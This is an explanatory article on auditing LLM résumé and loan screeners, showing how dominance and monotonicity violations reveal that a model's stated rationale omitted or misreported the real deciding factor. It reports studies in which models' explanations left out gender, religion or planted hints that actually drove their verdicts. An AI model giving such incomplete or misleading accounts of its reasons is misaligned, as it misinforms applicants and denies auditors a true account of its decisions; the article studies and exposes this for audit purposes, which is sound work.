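# Dominance and monotonicity violations as evidence that a language model's stated reasons are unfaithful

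## What is a faithful rationale, and how can holistic weighing excuse inconsistency?

Employers use large language models (LLMs), programs that read text and write text in reply, to screen job applications. Lenders and universities could use them in the same way. The model receives an application and a job description, and returns a verdict (accept or reject, a score, or a choice between applicants). Usually it also returns a rationale, which gives its reasons for the verdict in ordinary language. A rejected applicant or an outside auditor may then want to know whether those reasons really produced the verdict. Inconsistent verdicts are evidence that they did not, but often weak evidence, because anyone defending the verdicts can reply that the model weighed many factors at once.

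*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the appeal of these systems partly to their rationales, which a person can read, and partly to their ability to handle free-form text. The paper also repeats an estimate that roughly 90% of employers use AI tools to filter and rank candidates, but qualifies it with "allegedly".

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built a résumé screener and ran four LLMs on 210 résumés for 14 job roles, asking for judgments in six forms, from pass or fail to a ranking of several candidates. The models' decisions often diverged from their justifications. The audit checked observable consistency, meaning whether the decision, the assessment of each qualification and the stated reasons agreed with one another and with the résumé. Roy et al. state that this does not establish whether an explanation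 represents the model's internal computation. A rationale can agree with the verdict and with everything in the résumé and still be a false account of how the model reached that verdict.

### Faithful reasons and convincing reasons

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its result. Some systems use a separate component, trained on examples of written explanations, to explain a decision after it has been made. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this doesn't guarantee faithfulness, however well written the explanation is. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached reasons for the real ones. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst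 outcome in this case, because the judge acts on it.

A faithful rationale correctly reports what produced the verdict. A rationale can fail by omitting a factor that mattered or by citing one that did not. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call a rationale with the first fault incomplete and one with the second unsound. By their definitions, a rationale is complete if it credits every distinct piece of information in the application that has a causal effect on the answer, and sound if every piece it credits has such an effect. If a model accepts an applicant "for her strong work sample" when her home address settled the matter and the work sample made no difference, the rationale is both incomplete and unsound.

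Under that definition, a factor either had an effect or had none. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. For each piece of information, they estimate how much the model's answers shift when only that piece changes, and how often the model's explanations imply that it had an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. A model scores well if its explanations more often cite the information that has more effect on its answers.

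Matton and colleagues open with a hiring decision put to GPT-3.5, now an old model. Two people apply for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of cases, age in 62%, and gender never. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the 54-year-old, now a woman, won 70% of the time, and the explanations still never mentioned gender. The explanations were therefore incomplete, but only the swap showed this. One explanation from the first version favoured the younger candidate for her problem-solving skills, and one from the second favoured the older candidate for her longer experience of life and work. Either explanation would seem sensible to a recruiter who saw only that case.

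The swap, like every test of faithfulness, is indirect. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes in its review of the field. Comparing verdicts across applicants is another proxy. Its weak point is the assumption that the verdicts should agree, because whether that holds depends on how the model combines what it reads.

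### Adding up, setting minimums, and judging the whole

Hiring textbooks describe a few standard ways to turn several ratings into one decision. Under a compensatory rule, strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. In an example from eCampusOntario's *Common Decision-Making Models*, an employer hiring a project manager gives a weight of 1 to how the candidate dresses and a weight of 5 to giving a client bad news. The employer multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results, so a high rating for giving bad news can make up for a low rating for dress.

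A threshold rule doesn't allow such trade-offs. It rejects any applicant who falls below the minimum on a criterion, whatever their other strengths. eCampusOntario's *A Practical Approach to Setting Cut-off Scores* gives the example of a fire service that asks for at least 3 out of 5 on every requirement. A candidate who scores below 3 on the physical test is rejected, even with top marks on everything else.

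Real screening systems can combine weighted scoring with eligibility conditions. The rubric in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) combines seven criteria, including required skills, experience and seniority, into a weighted match score from 0 to 100. Two eligibility conditions determine whether preferred skills and education count toward the score.

Holistic weighing is the third way, and the one that causes trouble for an auditor. The judge considers all the factors together, with no published weights or formula. A recruiter might read the whole file and decide that an excellent work sample makes up for thin references, without being able to say by how many points. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, define holistic methods by their reliance on judgment or intuition, where a mechanical method would apply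 one formula to every case. Holistic judges can still give reasons, and Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, stress that they often do. A judgment made "in the mind" counts as holistic even when it comes with a full explanation.

Kuncel and colleagues pooled studies that compared holistic and mechanical ways of combining the same information, and found that the mechanical approach improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%. Part of the reason is that human judges weigh factors inconsistently, and may count past achievements more for one candidate than for the next. The holistic approach is still the most common, so someone who defends two verdicts that seem inconsistent by pointing to the whole picture is appealing to normal practice.

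In one experiment, an LLM behaved as if it were weighing everything together. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, rate every pairing of 10,800 synthetic freelancer profiles with 16 project briefs. The model received no weights, yet a plain weighted sum of the profile's attributes accounted for about 90% of the variation in its ratings. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's rating by 2.25 points on a ten-point scale, and badly mismatched skills lowered it by 0.7. The weights also shifted somewhat with the case: the penalty for too little experience was larger when the brief asked for full-time work, and slightly smaller for men with Arabic-sounding names. Outsiders could recover these weights only by running a very large number of cases.

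When the weights are unknown, the same ratings can support opposite rankings. Meijer and colleagues illustrate this with five invented candidates, each rated on a cognitive test, conscientiousness, life history and an interview. With equal weights, the fourth candidate beats the second by 13.5 to 13. If the test and the interview count double, the second beats the fourth by 20.5 to 19.5. An outsider who saw only the two candidates and their final order could not call either result a mistake.

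### Four applicants

Suppose an employer has an LLM screen applicants on four stated criteria, meaning the considerations listed in the instructions or the rationale as deciding the verdict. Every applicant has an undisputed rating from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and a higher rating is better.

| Applicant | Experience | Degree grade | Work sample | References | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
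| Ana | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Accept |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Reject |
| Chloe | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Accept |
| Dev | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Reject |

The rationale for Chloe cites her "useful practical experience" as a strength, while the rationale for Dev discounts his much longer record on the ground that "experience alone does not qualify him". Dev has good reason to object, because he has the top rating for experience, Chloe has a 2, and he also did better on the work sample.

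He would have a hard time proving anything from it. With equal weights, Chloe and Dev tie at 14 points each. If the degree counts double, Chloe has 19, Ana has 17 and Dev has 16, so a pass mark of 17 lets in both women and keeps Dev out. Under this rule, experience counts in everybody's favour but for less than the degree, so both remarks about experience can be true. A minimum of 3 for the degree would also explain the verdicts, since it excludes only Dev. The fire service's rule, a minimum of 3 on everything, would not, because it excludes Chloe too. The rationales could have been clearer about how much the degree mattered, but the verdicts do not contradict each other, and an employer could honestly defend them.

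Ben's case is different because he matches Ana on experience, work sample and references, and has a better degree. With equal weights, he scores 15 points to her 14. If the degree counts double, the rule used to dismiss Dev's complaint, he scores 19 to her 17, which puts him two points above the pass mark. He also meets the minimum of 3 for the degree. No other choice of weights or minimums could favour Ana, since he is at least as good as her on every rating. The invented candidates in Meijer and colleagues' tutorial include a similar pair. The fifth candidate is at least as good as the first on all four ratings, and scores higher under both sets of weights, by 17 to 15 and by 25 to 22.

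Shifting weights could explain the two verdicts. Like the human judges in the studies that Kuncel and colleagues discuss, the model might have judged Ana mainly on her experience, where she has a 4, and Ben mainly on his references, where he has a 3. But then the two applicants would have faced different standards, and something must have made the standards differ. If neither rationale includes that factor, both leave out part of the reason for the verdicts.

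### Dominance and monotonicity

Ben and Ana are an example of dominance. One applicant dominates another if the first is at least as strong on every criterion compared, so two applicants with identical ratings dominate each other. Some definitions, such as the one in *Consumer Behavior in the Choice of Mode of Transport*, also require the dominant option to be better on at least one attribute. Two applicants form a dominated pair if one dominates the other, whatever their verdicts. A dominance violation occurs when the dominating applicant gets the worse verdict, as Ben did. Castleman and colleagues make a closely related idea an axiom of valid résumé screening. Under their axiom, a candidate who has all of another's relevant qualifications and some more should be preferred, and candidates with the same relevant qualifications should count as equal. They regard this as a minimum requirement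 for any rational screening process, however complicated the rest of its reasoning.

Monotonicity means that the verdict on a single application should not get worse when a factor that counts as a strength improves and nothing else changes. Suppose somebody resubmits Ana's accepted application with her degree raised from a 3 to a 4. If the model now rejects her, it has violated monotonicity.

Common sense is not always a reliable guide to which factors count as strengths. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, Gemini gave lower scores to freelancers who asked for less than the client's target rate, as well as to those who asked for more, and one of its explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience. A drop in score after a price cut is therefore a violation only if the instructions or the rationale had counted a low price as a strength.

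The two tests are different, even though the edited Ana has exactly the same four ratings as Ben. Ben has a different name, different former employers and a different way of describing himself, and something in his file that the four ratings do not capture might account for his rejection. Ana's two applications differ only in the degree, which makes the comparison cleaner. But someone must be able to alter an application and run the model on it again, whereas comparing Ana with Ben requires only the existing ratings and verdicts.

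## Which inconsistencies can no weighing of criteria excuse?

Ben's rejection was hard to defend because he matched or beat Ana on every rating, so no choice of weights or minimums could put her ahead. It wouldn't help the employer to say that the model judges holistically, combining the ratings in some subtler way that nobody has written down, provided that a better rating never counts against an applicant. Under that condition, a single test shows whether any way of combining the ratings could produce a given set of verdicts.

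### The representation result

We can write each applicant's ratings as a list of numbers, such as (4, 3, 4, 3) for Ana, where a higher number is better on every criterion. If less is better, as with unexplained absences, we put a minus sign in front of the number. Applicant x dominates applicant y if x's number is at least as high as y's on every criterion. Every applicant therefore dominates themselves, and if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. In many pairs, neither applicant dominates the other. For example, Chloe has a better degree than Dev, but he has more experience.

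A scoring rule turns each list of ratings into one score, and everyone whose score reaches a chosen cutoff is accepted. The rule is monotone if a list never scores lower than one it dominates, so a monotone rule can't produce a dominance violation. Raising a single rating produces a list that dominates the old one, so a monotone rule can't produce a monotonicity violation either.

Given any finite pool of applicants with accept or reject verdicts, some monotone score and cutoff reproduce all the verdicts if and only if no rejected applicant dominates an accepted one.

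For one half of the proof, suppose that a rejected applicant dominates an accepted one. Under a monotone score, the rejected applicant scores at least as high as the accepted one, whose score reached the cutoff. The rejected applicant's score therefore also reaches the cutoff, so the rule would have accepted both.

For the other half, suppose that no rejected applicant dominates an accepted one. Let an applicant's score be 1 if they dominate at least one accepted applicant and 0 otherwise, with a cutoff of 1 for acceptance. This rule reproduces every acceptance, because accepted applicants dominate themselves, and every rejection, because by assumption no rejected applicant dominates an accepted one. The score is also monotone. If x dominates y and y dominates an accepted applicant, then x dominates that accepted applicant too, so x also scores 1.

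The verdicts on Ana, Chloe and Dev fit a monotone rule that accepts Ana, Chloe and anyone who dominates either of them. Dev dominates neither, because his degree grade is lower than both of theirs. No monotone rule fits all four verdicts, because Ben dominates Ana but was rejected while she was accepted.

The rule in the proof would be a poor way to hire people, because it has only two scores and depends entirely on past acceptances, but the proof requires only that such a rule exist. If a pool has no violations, some monotone rule could have produced the verdicts, but the model may have used that rule, another one or none. A violation is more informative, because the proof shows that no monotone rule, however complicated, could have produced the verdicts.

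### Which rules does this cover?

A weighted sum is monotone if no weight is negative, because raising a rating then never lowers the total. Minimum requirements are also monotone if an applicant's score is the smallest margin by which any rating exceeds its minimum. The applicant passes if this score is zero or more, and improving a rating can't lower it.

Under a lexicographic rule, the employer compares applicants on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words. If ratings run from 1 to 5, an applicant's score can be their ratings written in order of importance and read as a single number. If the order is degree, experience, work sample and references, Chloe has 5234, Ben 4443, Ana 3443 and Dev 2543. With a cutoff of 3000, Chloe and Ana pass and Dev fails, so this rule is one more honest defence of his rejection. Ben also passes,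 because his number is higher than Ana's at the first digit where they differ. The same is true of anyone who dominates an applicant with different ratings.

Criteria can also reinforce each other. An employer who values long experience more when the references confirm it might add experience times references to the total. With positive ratings, raising either one can't lower this product. A higher rating can also still raise the total when criteria partly duplicate each other. If experience and a degree teach some of the same things, the employer might score them as experience plus degree minus a tenth of their product. On a five-point scale, one more point of experience still adds at least half a point to the total.

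Weights can vary between applicants and still pass the test. An employer might score everyone by the sum of their two lowest ratings. References would then matter for one applicant and experience for another, but Ben would still score 7 to Ana's 6 because the same rule picks the ratings for both.

To justify Ben's rejection on the four criteria, the employer would therefore have to claim that his better degree counted against him.

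### More permissive than adding up points

Some sets of verdicts pass the test even though no weighted sum could produce them. Suppose an employer rates applicants from 0 to 5 on programming and on design. The model accepts one applicant with (0, 3) and another with (3, 0), but rejects a third with (2, 2).

No weighted sum with non-negative weights gives these verdicts. The two accepted applicants both reach the cutoff, so the average of their scores reaches it too. That average is the score of an imaginary applicant with (1.5, 1.5). The rejected applicant is better than the imaginary one on both criteria, so they score at least as much and should have been accepted.

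But the rule "at least 3 on either criterion" produces all three verdicts and is sensible for a team that needs a specialist. The rejected applicant has a 2 wherever one of the others has a 3, and so dominates neither of them. Tao (2025), in *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, draws a similar set of points, which a monotone rule can separate but a weighted sum cannot.

These verdicts would disprove the employer's claim if the employer had said that the model adds up weighted points, but not if the claim were only that the model weighs everything together. An auditor therefore can't infer a contradiction just from failing to find weights.

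### Scores and rankings

The same argument works when the model gives scores instead of verdicts. A monotone rule can reproduce the scores if and only if no applicant scores lower than someone they dominate. *On the monotonization of the training set* (Takhanov, 2007) builds such a rule by giving each profile the highest score among the applicants it dominates. A profile that dominates nobody can get the lowest score in the pool. The rule gives each applicant at least the score the model gave them, because every applicant dominates themselves. It would give them more only if they dominated someone with a higher score, which the condition excludes. With 1 for accept and 0 for reject, this is the rule in the earlier proof.

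A model's scores can reveal violations that its verdicts don't. If Ben is at least as good as Ana on every criterion, and the model accepts both but gives Ana 82 and Ben 78, only the scores are inconsistent.

A ranking can be treated as scores by numbering its places from the bottom up. But a ranking without ties has to put two applicants with identical ratings in some order, so a pair should count as a violation only if the lower-ranked applicant dominates the other and is strictly better on at least one criterion. The same applies to a forced choice between two applicants.

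### How many verdicts would have to change?

A single violation shows that no monotone rule produced the verdicts. For a whole pool, an auditor will also want to know how far the verdicts are from fitting such a rule. Here are six more applicants, rated on two criteria.

| Applicant | Work sample | Experience | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 2 | 4 | Accept |
| Femi | 3 | 3 | Accept |
| Gita | 4 | 1 | Accept |
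| Hugo | 5 | 5 | Reject |
| Iris | 4 | 2 | Reject |
| Jon | 1 | 5 | Reject |

Hugo dominates all three accepted applicants, and Iris dominates Gita, so there are four violations. They can be drawn with a dot for each applicant and a line between the two members of each violating pair. *Streaming Algorithms for Monotonicity Testing* (2026) calls this drawing the violation graph.

Counting violations exaggerates the problem, since Hugo's rejection alone accounts for three of the four. A fairer measure is the smallest number of verdicts that must change before a monotone rule could produce them all, which is two in this pool. Accepting both Hugo and Iris removes every violation, and a single change can't, because the pairs Hugo–Eva and Iris–Gita have nobody in common.

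In general, at least one verdict in every violating pair must change, because a pair in which neither changes is still a violation. This means the changed verdicts must touch every line in the drawing.

Changing verdicts only within a set of applicants that touches every line is also enough to remove every violation. The applicants outside the set contain no violation, so the rule "accept everyone who dominates an accepted applicant" reproduces their verdicts. If we then apply the same rule to the applicants in the set, every verdict in the pool comes from one monotone rule. The fewest changes needed is therefore the size of the smallest set of applicants that touches every line. *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing* (2020) credits this fact to Fischer, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, in *Monotonicity testing over general poset domains*.

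A theorem by Dénes König gives another way to find the number. If a graph's dots fall into two groups and its lines run only between the groups, the smallest set of dots that touches every line is exactly as large as the largest matching, which is a set of lines no two of which share a dot. The violation graph meets this condition because every line joins a rejected applicant to an accepted one. In a dispute, an auditor who can list 30 violating pairs in which no applicant appears twice has proved that at least 30 verdicts must change, and the employer can check the list pair by pair.

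The number doesn't show which verdicts are faulty. With Hugo accepted, the employer could fix the inconsistency by either accepting Iris or rejecting Gita, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either.

Changing the verdict with the most violations first can also take more changes than necessary. *Two polynomial algorithms for relabeling non-monotone data* (Feelders, Velikova and Daniels, 2006) gives an example with seven cases. One case forms violating pairs with three others, each of which also forms a violating pair with a different fourth case. Starting with the first case leaves three separate pairs and so takes four changes, but changing only the three cases it conflicts with removes every violation. The paper's exact method always finds the minimum number of changes, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of cases. A simpler step-by-step method found the minimum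 in 18 of the paper's 24 artificial data sets.

Scores need a slightly different drawing, because an applicant's score may be too low compared with one person's and too high compared with another's. If three applicants, each dominating the one before, score 9, 7 and 5 from weakest to strongest, all three pairs are violations and at least two scores must change. But any two of the pairs share an applicant, so the largest matching contains only one pair. *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (Yoshida, 2026) avoids this by giving each applicant two dots, one for pairs in which they are weaker and one for pairs in which they are stronger. The largest matching then has two lines, and its size again equals the fewest changes needed.

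Takhanov shows that the minimum can be computed efficiently when the possible verdicts can all be ranked from worst to best, such as accept or reject, scores, or places in a ranking. The problem is intractable in general when some verdicts are neither better nor worse than others, such as offers from two different teams.

An auditor might have everyone's ratings but need to request each verdict separately. Tao proves that any method that reliably finds the best-fitting monotone rule must look up a number of verdicts proportional to the size of the pool. Telling a consistent pool from a badly inconsistent one requires far fewer verdicts. Suppose that at least 1,000 of 10,000 verdicts would have to change to make a pool consistent. Then the pool contains at least 1,000 violating pairs with nobody in common. A random sample of 320 applicants includes both members of any given pair about once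 in a thousand tries, so it will contain about one complete pair on average. Yoshida describes the classic test by Fischer and colleagues as needing a sample of roughly this order, which grows with the square root of the pool size. The test reports a problem only when it has found a violation, so it never flags a consistent pool.

### The same constraint in the law of precedent

Lawyers argue similarly from earlier decisions. If the facts of one case were enough for the plaintiff to win, a plaintiff with a stronger case should win too, *a fortiori* ("with all the more reason"). The philosopher John Horty made this a formal constraint in his result model of precedent.

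Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, describe each case by its values on several dimensions, and order the values on each dimension by how strongly they favour one side. A past decision forces the same outcome in any new case that is at least as strong for the winning side on every dimension. In their example, a 30-year-old with five previous offences was classified as at high risk of reoffending. If being younger and having more previous offences both raise the risk, a 24-year-old with ten offences must also be classified as high-risk.

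In hiring, a model that accepts an applicant must also accept everyone who dominates that applicant, and if it rejects an applicant, it must also reject everyone that applicant dominates. Suppose the model has accepted Ana and Chloe and rejected Dev. It must then accept a newcomer with (5, 3, 4, 4), who dominates Ana, and reject one with (4, 2, 4, 3), whom Dev dominates. A third newcomer, with (3, 4, 5, 2), dominates neither Ana nor Chloe and isn't dominated by Dev, so the model can accept or reject him.

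If Ben is added to the precedents, another applicant with exactly Ana's ratings would have to be admitted because of Ana and rejected because of Ben. Horty calls such a set of cases inconsistent. Van Woerkom and colleagues show that a set of cases is consistent exactly when it forces no possible case to both outcomes. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, prove a legal counterpart of the representation result, namely that a set of cases is consistent if and only if some classifier that obeys the constraint in both directions gives every case in the set its actual outcome.

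*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) illustrates an inconsistency with two invented lawsuits over trade secrets. In both, the plaintiff had taken security measures, but competitors could work out the secret by taking the product apart. The first plaintiff won despite having told outsiders the secret. The second lost, even though that plaintiff had told nobody and the defendant had obtained the secret by deception.

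Di Florio and colleagues describe how common law systems deal with conflicting precedents. The more recent decision of the higher court prevails, and some courts may overrule their own earlier decisions. Similarly, an employer who changes the hiring policy halfway through the year can defend a conflict between old and new verdicts by pointing to the change. The employer can't use that defence for two conflicting verdicts given under the same policy.

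Horty also has a reason model, which takes account of the reasons the judge gives. As Liu and colleagues explain, a decision in the result model shows only that all the factors for the winning side together outweighed all those against it. In the reason model, the factors the judge cited outweighed the opposing factors on their own. Suppose a plaintiff wins a trade-secrets case and the judge cites only the defendant's deception, although the plaintiff had also taken security measures. Under the reason model, a later plaintiff who was deceived but had no security measures must also win, if nothing further counts against them. The result model would leave that later case open.

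A rationale can commit the model to more than its verdict does. If the model accepts Ana "because of her work sample", and this means that the sample alone outweighs her weaknesses, the model should also accept anyone with an equally good sample and no greater weaknesses, even someone with less experience. Checking for this would reveal many more conflicts than checking for plain dominance violations. Those conflicts would be easier to dispute, however, because a short rationale may give the main reason without implying that it was sufficient.

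Van Woerkom and colleagues also measure consistency as the percentage of cases in a set that are not part of any violation. Of the six applicants in the table, only Jon is in no violation, so consistency is 17%, although changing two verdicts would remove every violation. Both numbers are correct, but the percentage counts Eva and Femi as inconsistent only because the model rejected Hugo. An auditor who wants a figure that the employer can't call inflated should report the minimum number of verdict changes.

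### The same constraint in multi-criteria decision analysis

Multi-criteria decision analysis helps people choose between options, such as suppliers or building sites, on several criteria at once. Its analysts can rule out a dominated option before asking anyone about weights, because no monotone rule could make it the sole winner.

The dominance-based rough set approach, from the same field, sorts cases into ordered grades even when past decisions conflict. It keeps the conflicting decisions and marks them as doubtful. An acceptance is certain only if every applicant who dominates the accepted one was also accepted, and a rejection is certain only if every applicant the rejected one dominates was also rejected. Of the decisions on the six applicants, only Jon's rejection is certain.

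Another method corrects the grades. *A Novel Machine Learning Approach to Data Inconsistency (2021)* describes a procedure that looks for the new grades closest to the old ones that leave nobody below someone they dominate. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find these grades for a broad class of closeness measures. This method suits scores better than counting changes, because a count treats a one-point correction the same as a 40-point one.

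Tao insists on monotonicity because violations are hard to explain. His example is software that decides whether advertisements on two websites describe the same product. No account of how the software weighed the features would explain why it declared one pair of advertisements a match but not another pair that was at least as similar on every feature.

### What the result assumes

The list of criteria must be the same for everyone, and both sides must accept the ratings. Ben might not dominate Ana if the list included more criteria.

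Each criterion must also count in an agreed direction, whatever the other ratings are. Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that Horty's result model depends on this too. They repeat an example by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging but together are a reason to go. A simpler exception would be a job for which long experience is a drawback.

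Finally, the same rule and the same cutoff must apply to every applicant. An employer with ten places in January and two in February may properly reject a better applicant in February than one it accepted in January, so an auditor should compare people within one round of hiring for one job. Gemini's weights shifted with the brief in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, which is another reason not to mix jobs. But if the cutoff may differ for each applicant in the same round, the claim that the model weighed the criteria is compatible with every possible set of verdicts.

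## Stronger on the stated criteria, or on everything in the file?

Ben dominates Ana on four ratings, but the model read his whole file, which contains much more. Before calling his rejection a violation, an auditor must decide what to compare. The stated-criteria test compares two applicants only on the considerations that the rationales or the instructions name. The whole-file test compares them on every relevant fact the model received.

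If Ben dominates Ana on the stated criteria, and each criterion counted in the direction everyone assumed, then those criteria alone did not determine the two verdicts. The rationale may have omitted a factor that made the difference, or it may have misreported how the model used a stated criterion, for instance if the model counted a good degree against Ben. If a factor was omitted, the employer can still defend the verdicts themselves by naming it.

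That defence fails if Ben dominates Ana on the whole file, because the comparison already includes every relevant fact. No single rule, stated or unstated, could accept her and reject him while respecting the agreed directions. Unless the verdicts were unstable and would have differed on another run, the model must have counted an irrelevant fact, counted a relevant one in the wrong direction, or judged Ana and Ben by different standards.

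Whether one candidate dominates another depends on which attributes are compared. Castleman and colleagues divide a candidate's attributes into those that matter for the job and those that should not influence hiring, such as a name or an unrelated hobby. They compare candidates only on the attributes that matter, so Ben can dominate Ana even though their surnames differ.

Someone who is at least as strong on every relevant fact is also at least as strong on any subset of those facts. So if the stated criteria are all relevant, every whole-file violation is also a stated-criteria violation, but the reverse isn't true.

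### An employment gap in Ben's file

Suppose Ben's file also shows 14 months out of work, while Ana's shows no gap. Both sides agree that a gap can only count against an applicant. The instructions named the four criteria but didn't forbid the model from considering anything else. In its rationales, the model praises Ana's experience and work sample, describes Ben's references as "merely adequate", and doesn't mention the gap.

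| Applicant | Experience | Degree grade | Work sample | References | Months out of work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Accept |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 | Reject |

Neither applicant now dominates the other on the whole file, because Ben has the better degree and Ana has the unbroken work record. A simple rule could produce both verdicts. If the employer adds up the four ratings, subtracts a point for every full six months out of work, and accepts applicants with at least 14 points, Ana keeps her 14 and is accepted, while Ben drops from 15 to 13 and is rejected. The whole-file test therefore finds no violation.

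Ben still dominates Ana on the four stated criteria. If the gap took him below the pass mark, the rationale for rejecting him left out the deciding fact and cited his references instead, though Ana's have the same rating. The employer can defend the verdict only by admitting that the rationale was incomplete. The stated-criteria test shows that some factor is missing but not which one, so the gap is only a candidate.

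The missing factor may be a legitimate one. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that changed seven models' decisions on job, loan and university applications but that the models didn't cite as reasons. QwQ-32B's acceptance rate for job candidates was about four percentage points higher when their résumés showed Spanish language ability, although the job description didn't mention languages. The researchers warn that some of the factors their method finds may be legitimate criteria that went unmentioned. An employer might likewise argue that Ben's gap is a legitimate criterion.

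One of their loan cases would fail both tests. Two applications to Claude Sonnet 4 had identical financial details and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt-to-income ratio, and rejected the other, citing the same ratio as an insurmountable concern. The applicants tie on every relevant fact, so no legitimate lending reason left out of the rationales could explain the difference. A single pair might be a fluke, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

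### Does a short rationale claim to be complete?

An employer might fairly reply that nobody promised Ben a full list of reasons. If the auditor ignores the instructions and takes the stated criteria only from the two remarks about Chloe's and Dev's experience, Dev's rejection counts as a violation. But his low degree grade could explain the rejection, and the remark that experience "alone" did not qualify him implied that something else mattered. By this standard, almost any two-line rejection letter would count as unfaithful.

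Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers often mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread over many parts working in parallel, and a short text can only summarise it. To test this, they added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and examined the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. At least 80% of the explanations didn't mention the hint. They then drew 128 responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others. When the hint was a label in the question's metadata or a pattern of black squares, drawing more responses barely raised the chance of a mention.

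Models also omit reasons that the prompt gives them. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), language models explained decisions made by optimisation software. The researchers had the full set of reasons for these decisions and included them in the prompt, but the explanations mentioned on average only 64% of them in one domain and 69% in another. The figures rose to 84% and 85% when the prompt presented the reasons as a graph of how they were connected.

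Luo and colleagues take the stricter view that an explanation implies that any factor it doesn't cite as a reason was irrelevant to the answer. That is too strict for a letter that gives "the main reasons", which can reasonably omit a factor that moved the score slightly. It's harder to excuse leaving out the factor that separated an accepted applicant from a rejected one, especially when "14 months out of work" would have added only five words. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation has enough detail when an outsider could use it to reproduce the model's answer. Nobody could have predicted from the two rationales that Ana would succeed and Ben would fail.

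An auditor can borrow their method and ask the model for Ben's rationale 16 times. If several versions mention the gap, the one he received probably gave only some of the model's reasons. If none do, lack of space is a poor explanation for the omission. Either way, Ben was misinformed, because he got only one letter and it left out the gap.

The employer can remove the ambiguity by asking the model for "all factors that mattered". The model then presents its rationale as complete, so a stated-criteria violation shows that it isn't. But the request may not improve the rationale much. Luo and colleagues instructed three models to cite exactly the factors that influenced their answers to 100 questions designed to elicit social stereotypes. The correlation between what the models cited and what affected their answers rose from 0.78 to 0.81, from 0.73 to 0.74 and from 0.62 to 0.66 for the three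 models, all within the margin of error. A model could also list every fact in the file. The stated-criteria test would then be as hard to fail as the whole-file test, but the rationale would probably cite facts that had no effect.

A rubric fixed in advance changes the meaning of a violation more. Suppose the instructions tell the model to judge applicants only on the four criteria. If the model accepts Ana and rejects Ben, it has departed from the rubric, however brief its rationale was. The employer can no longer defend the decision by pointing to the gap, because the model wasn't allowed to count it. A rationale that openly cited the gap would be faithful, but it would also show that the model broke the rules.

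A published formula shows every factor that affects its result. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) gives the example of a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. In a simple linear model, each factor has a defined effect, so a clinician who changes a blood test from "pending" to "elevated" can check that the recommendation responds as it should. A chatbot can give fluent reasons without being tied to any fixed set of factors. Putting a rubric in its instructions gives the auditor a fixed set to check against, but doesn't guarantee that the model uses the rubric.

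### From free text to a list of criteria

Without a rubric, the auditor has to extract the criteria from the rationales. The usual method is to list the facts in the application and decide whether the rationale cites each one as a factor in the verdict. "Ben's degree is a clear strength" names a criterion, but "Ben has a degree in economics and worked in Leeds" only repeats facts from his file.

People and models can both identify which criteria a response cites reasonably well. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, two people independently labelled 100 responses and reached an agreement score of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best models matched the people's agreed labels 90% of the time. The cheaper model used in the main study matched them 84% of the time, and it tended to err by marking citations that the people didn't see. This is the safer mistake for a dominance test,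 because a longer list of criteria makes dominance harder to establish.

In a dominance test, a fact that the rationale disclaims should stay off the list. If Ben's rationale had stated that his gap played no part, the employer could not later use the gap to explain his rejection. Arcuschin and colleagues count a fact as cited even if the model dismisses it as "not a factor", while Luo and colleagues, whose prompts included hints from a user, don't count a hint that the model argues against.

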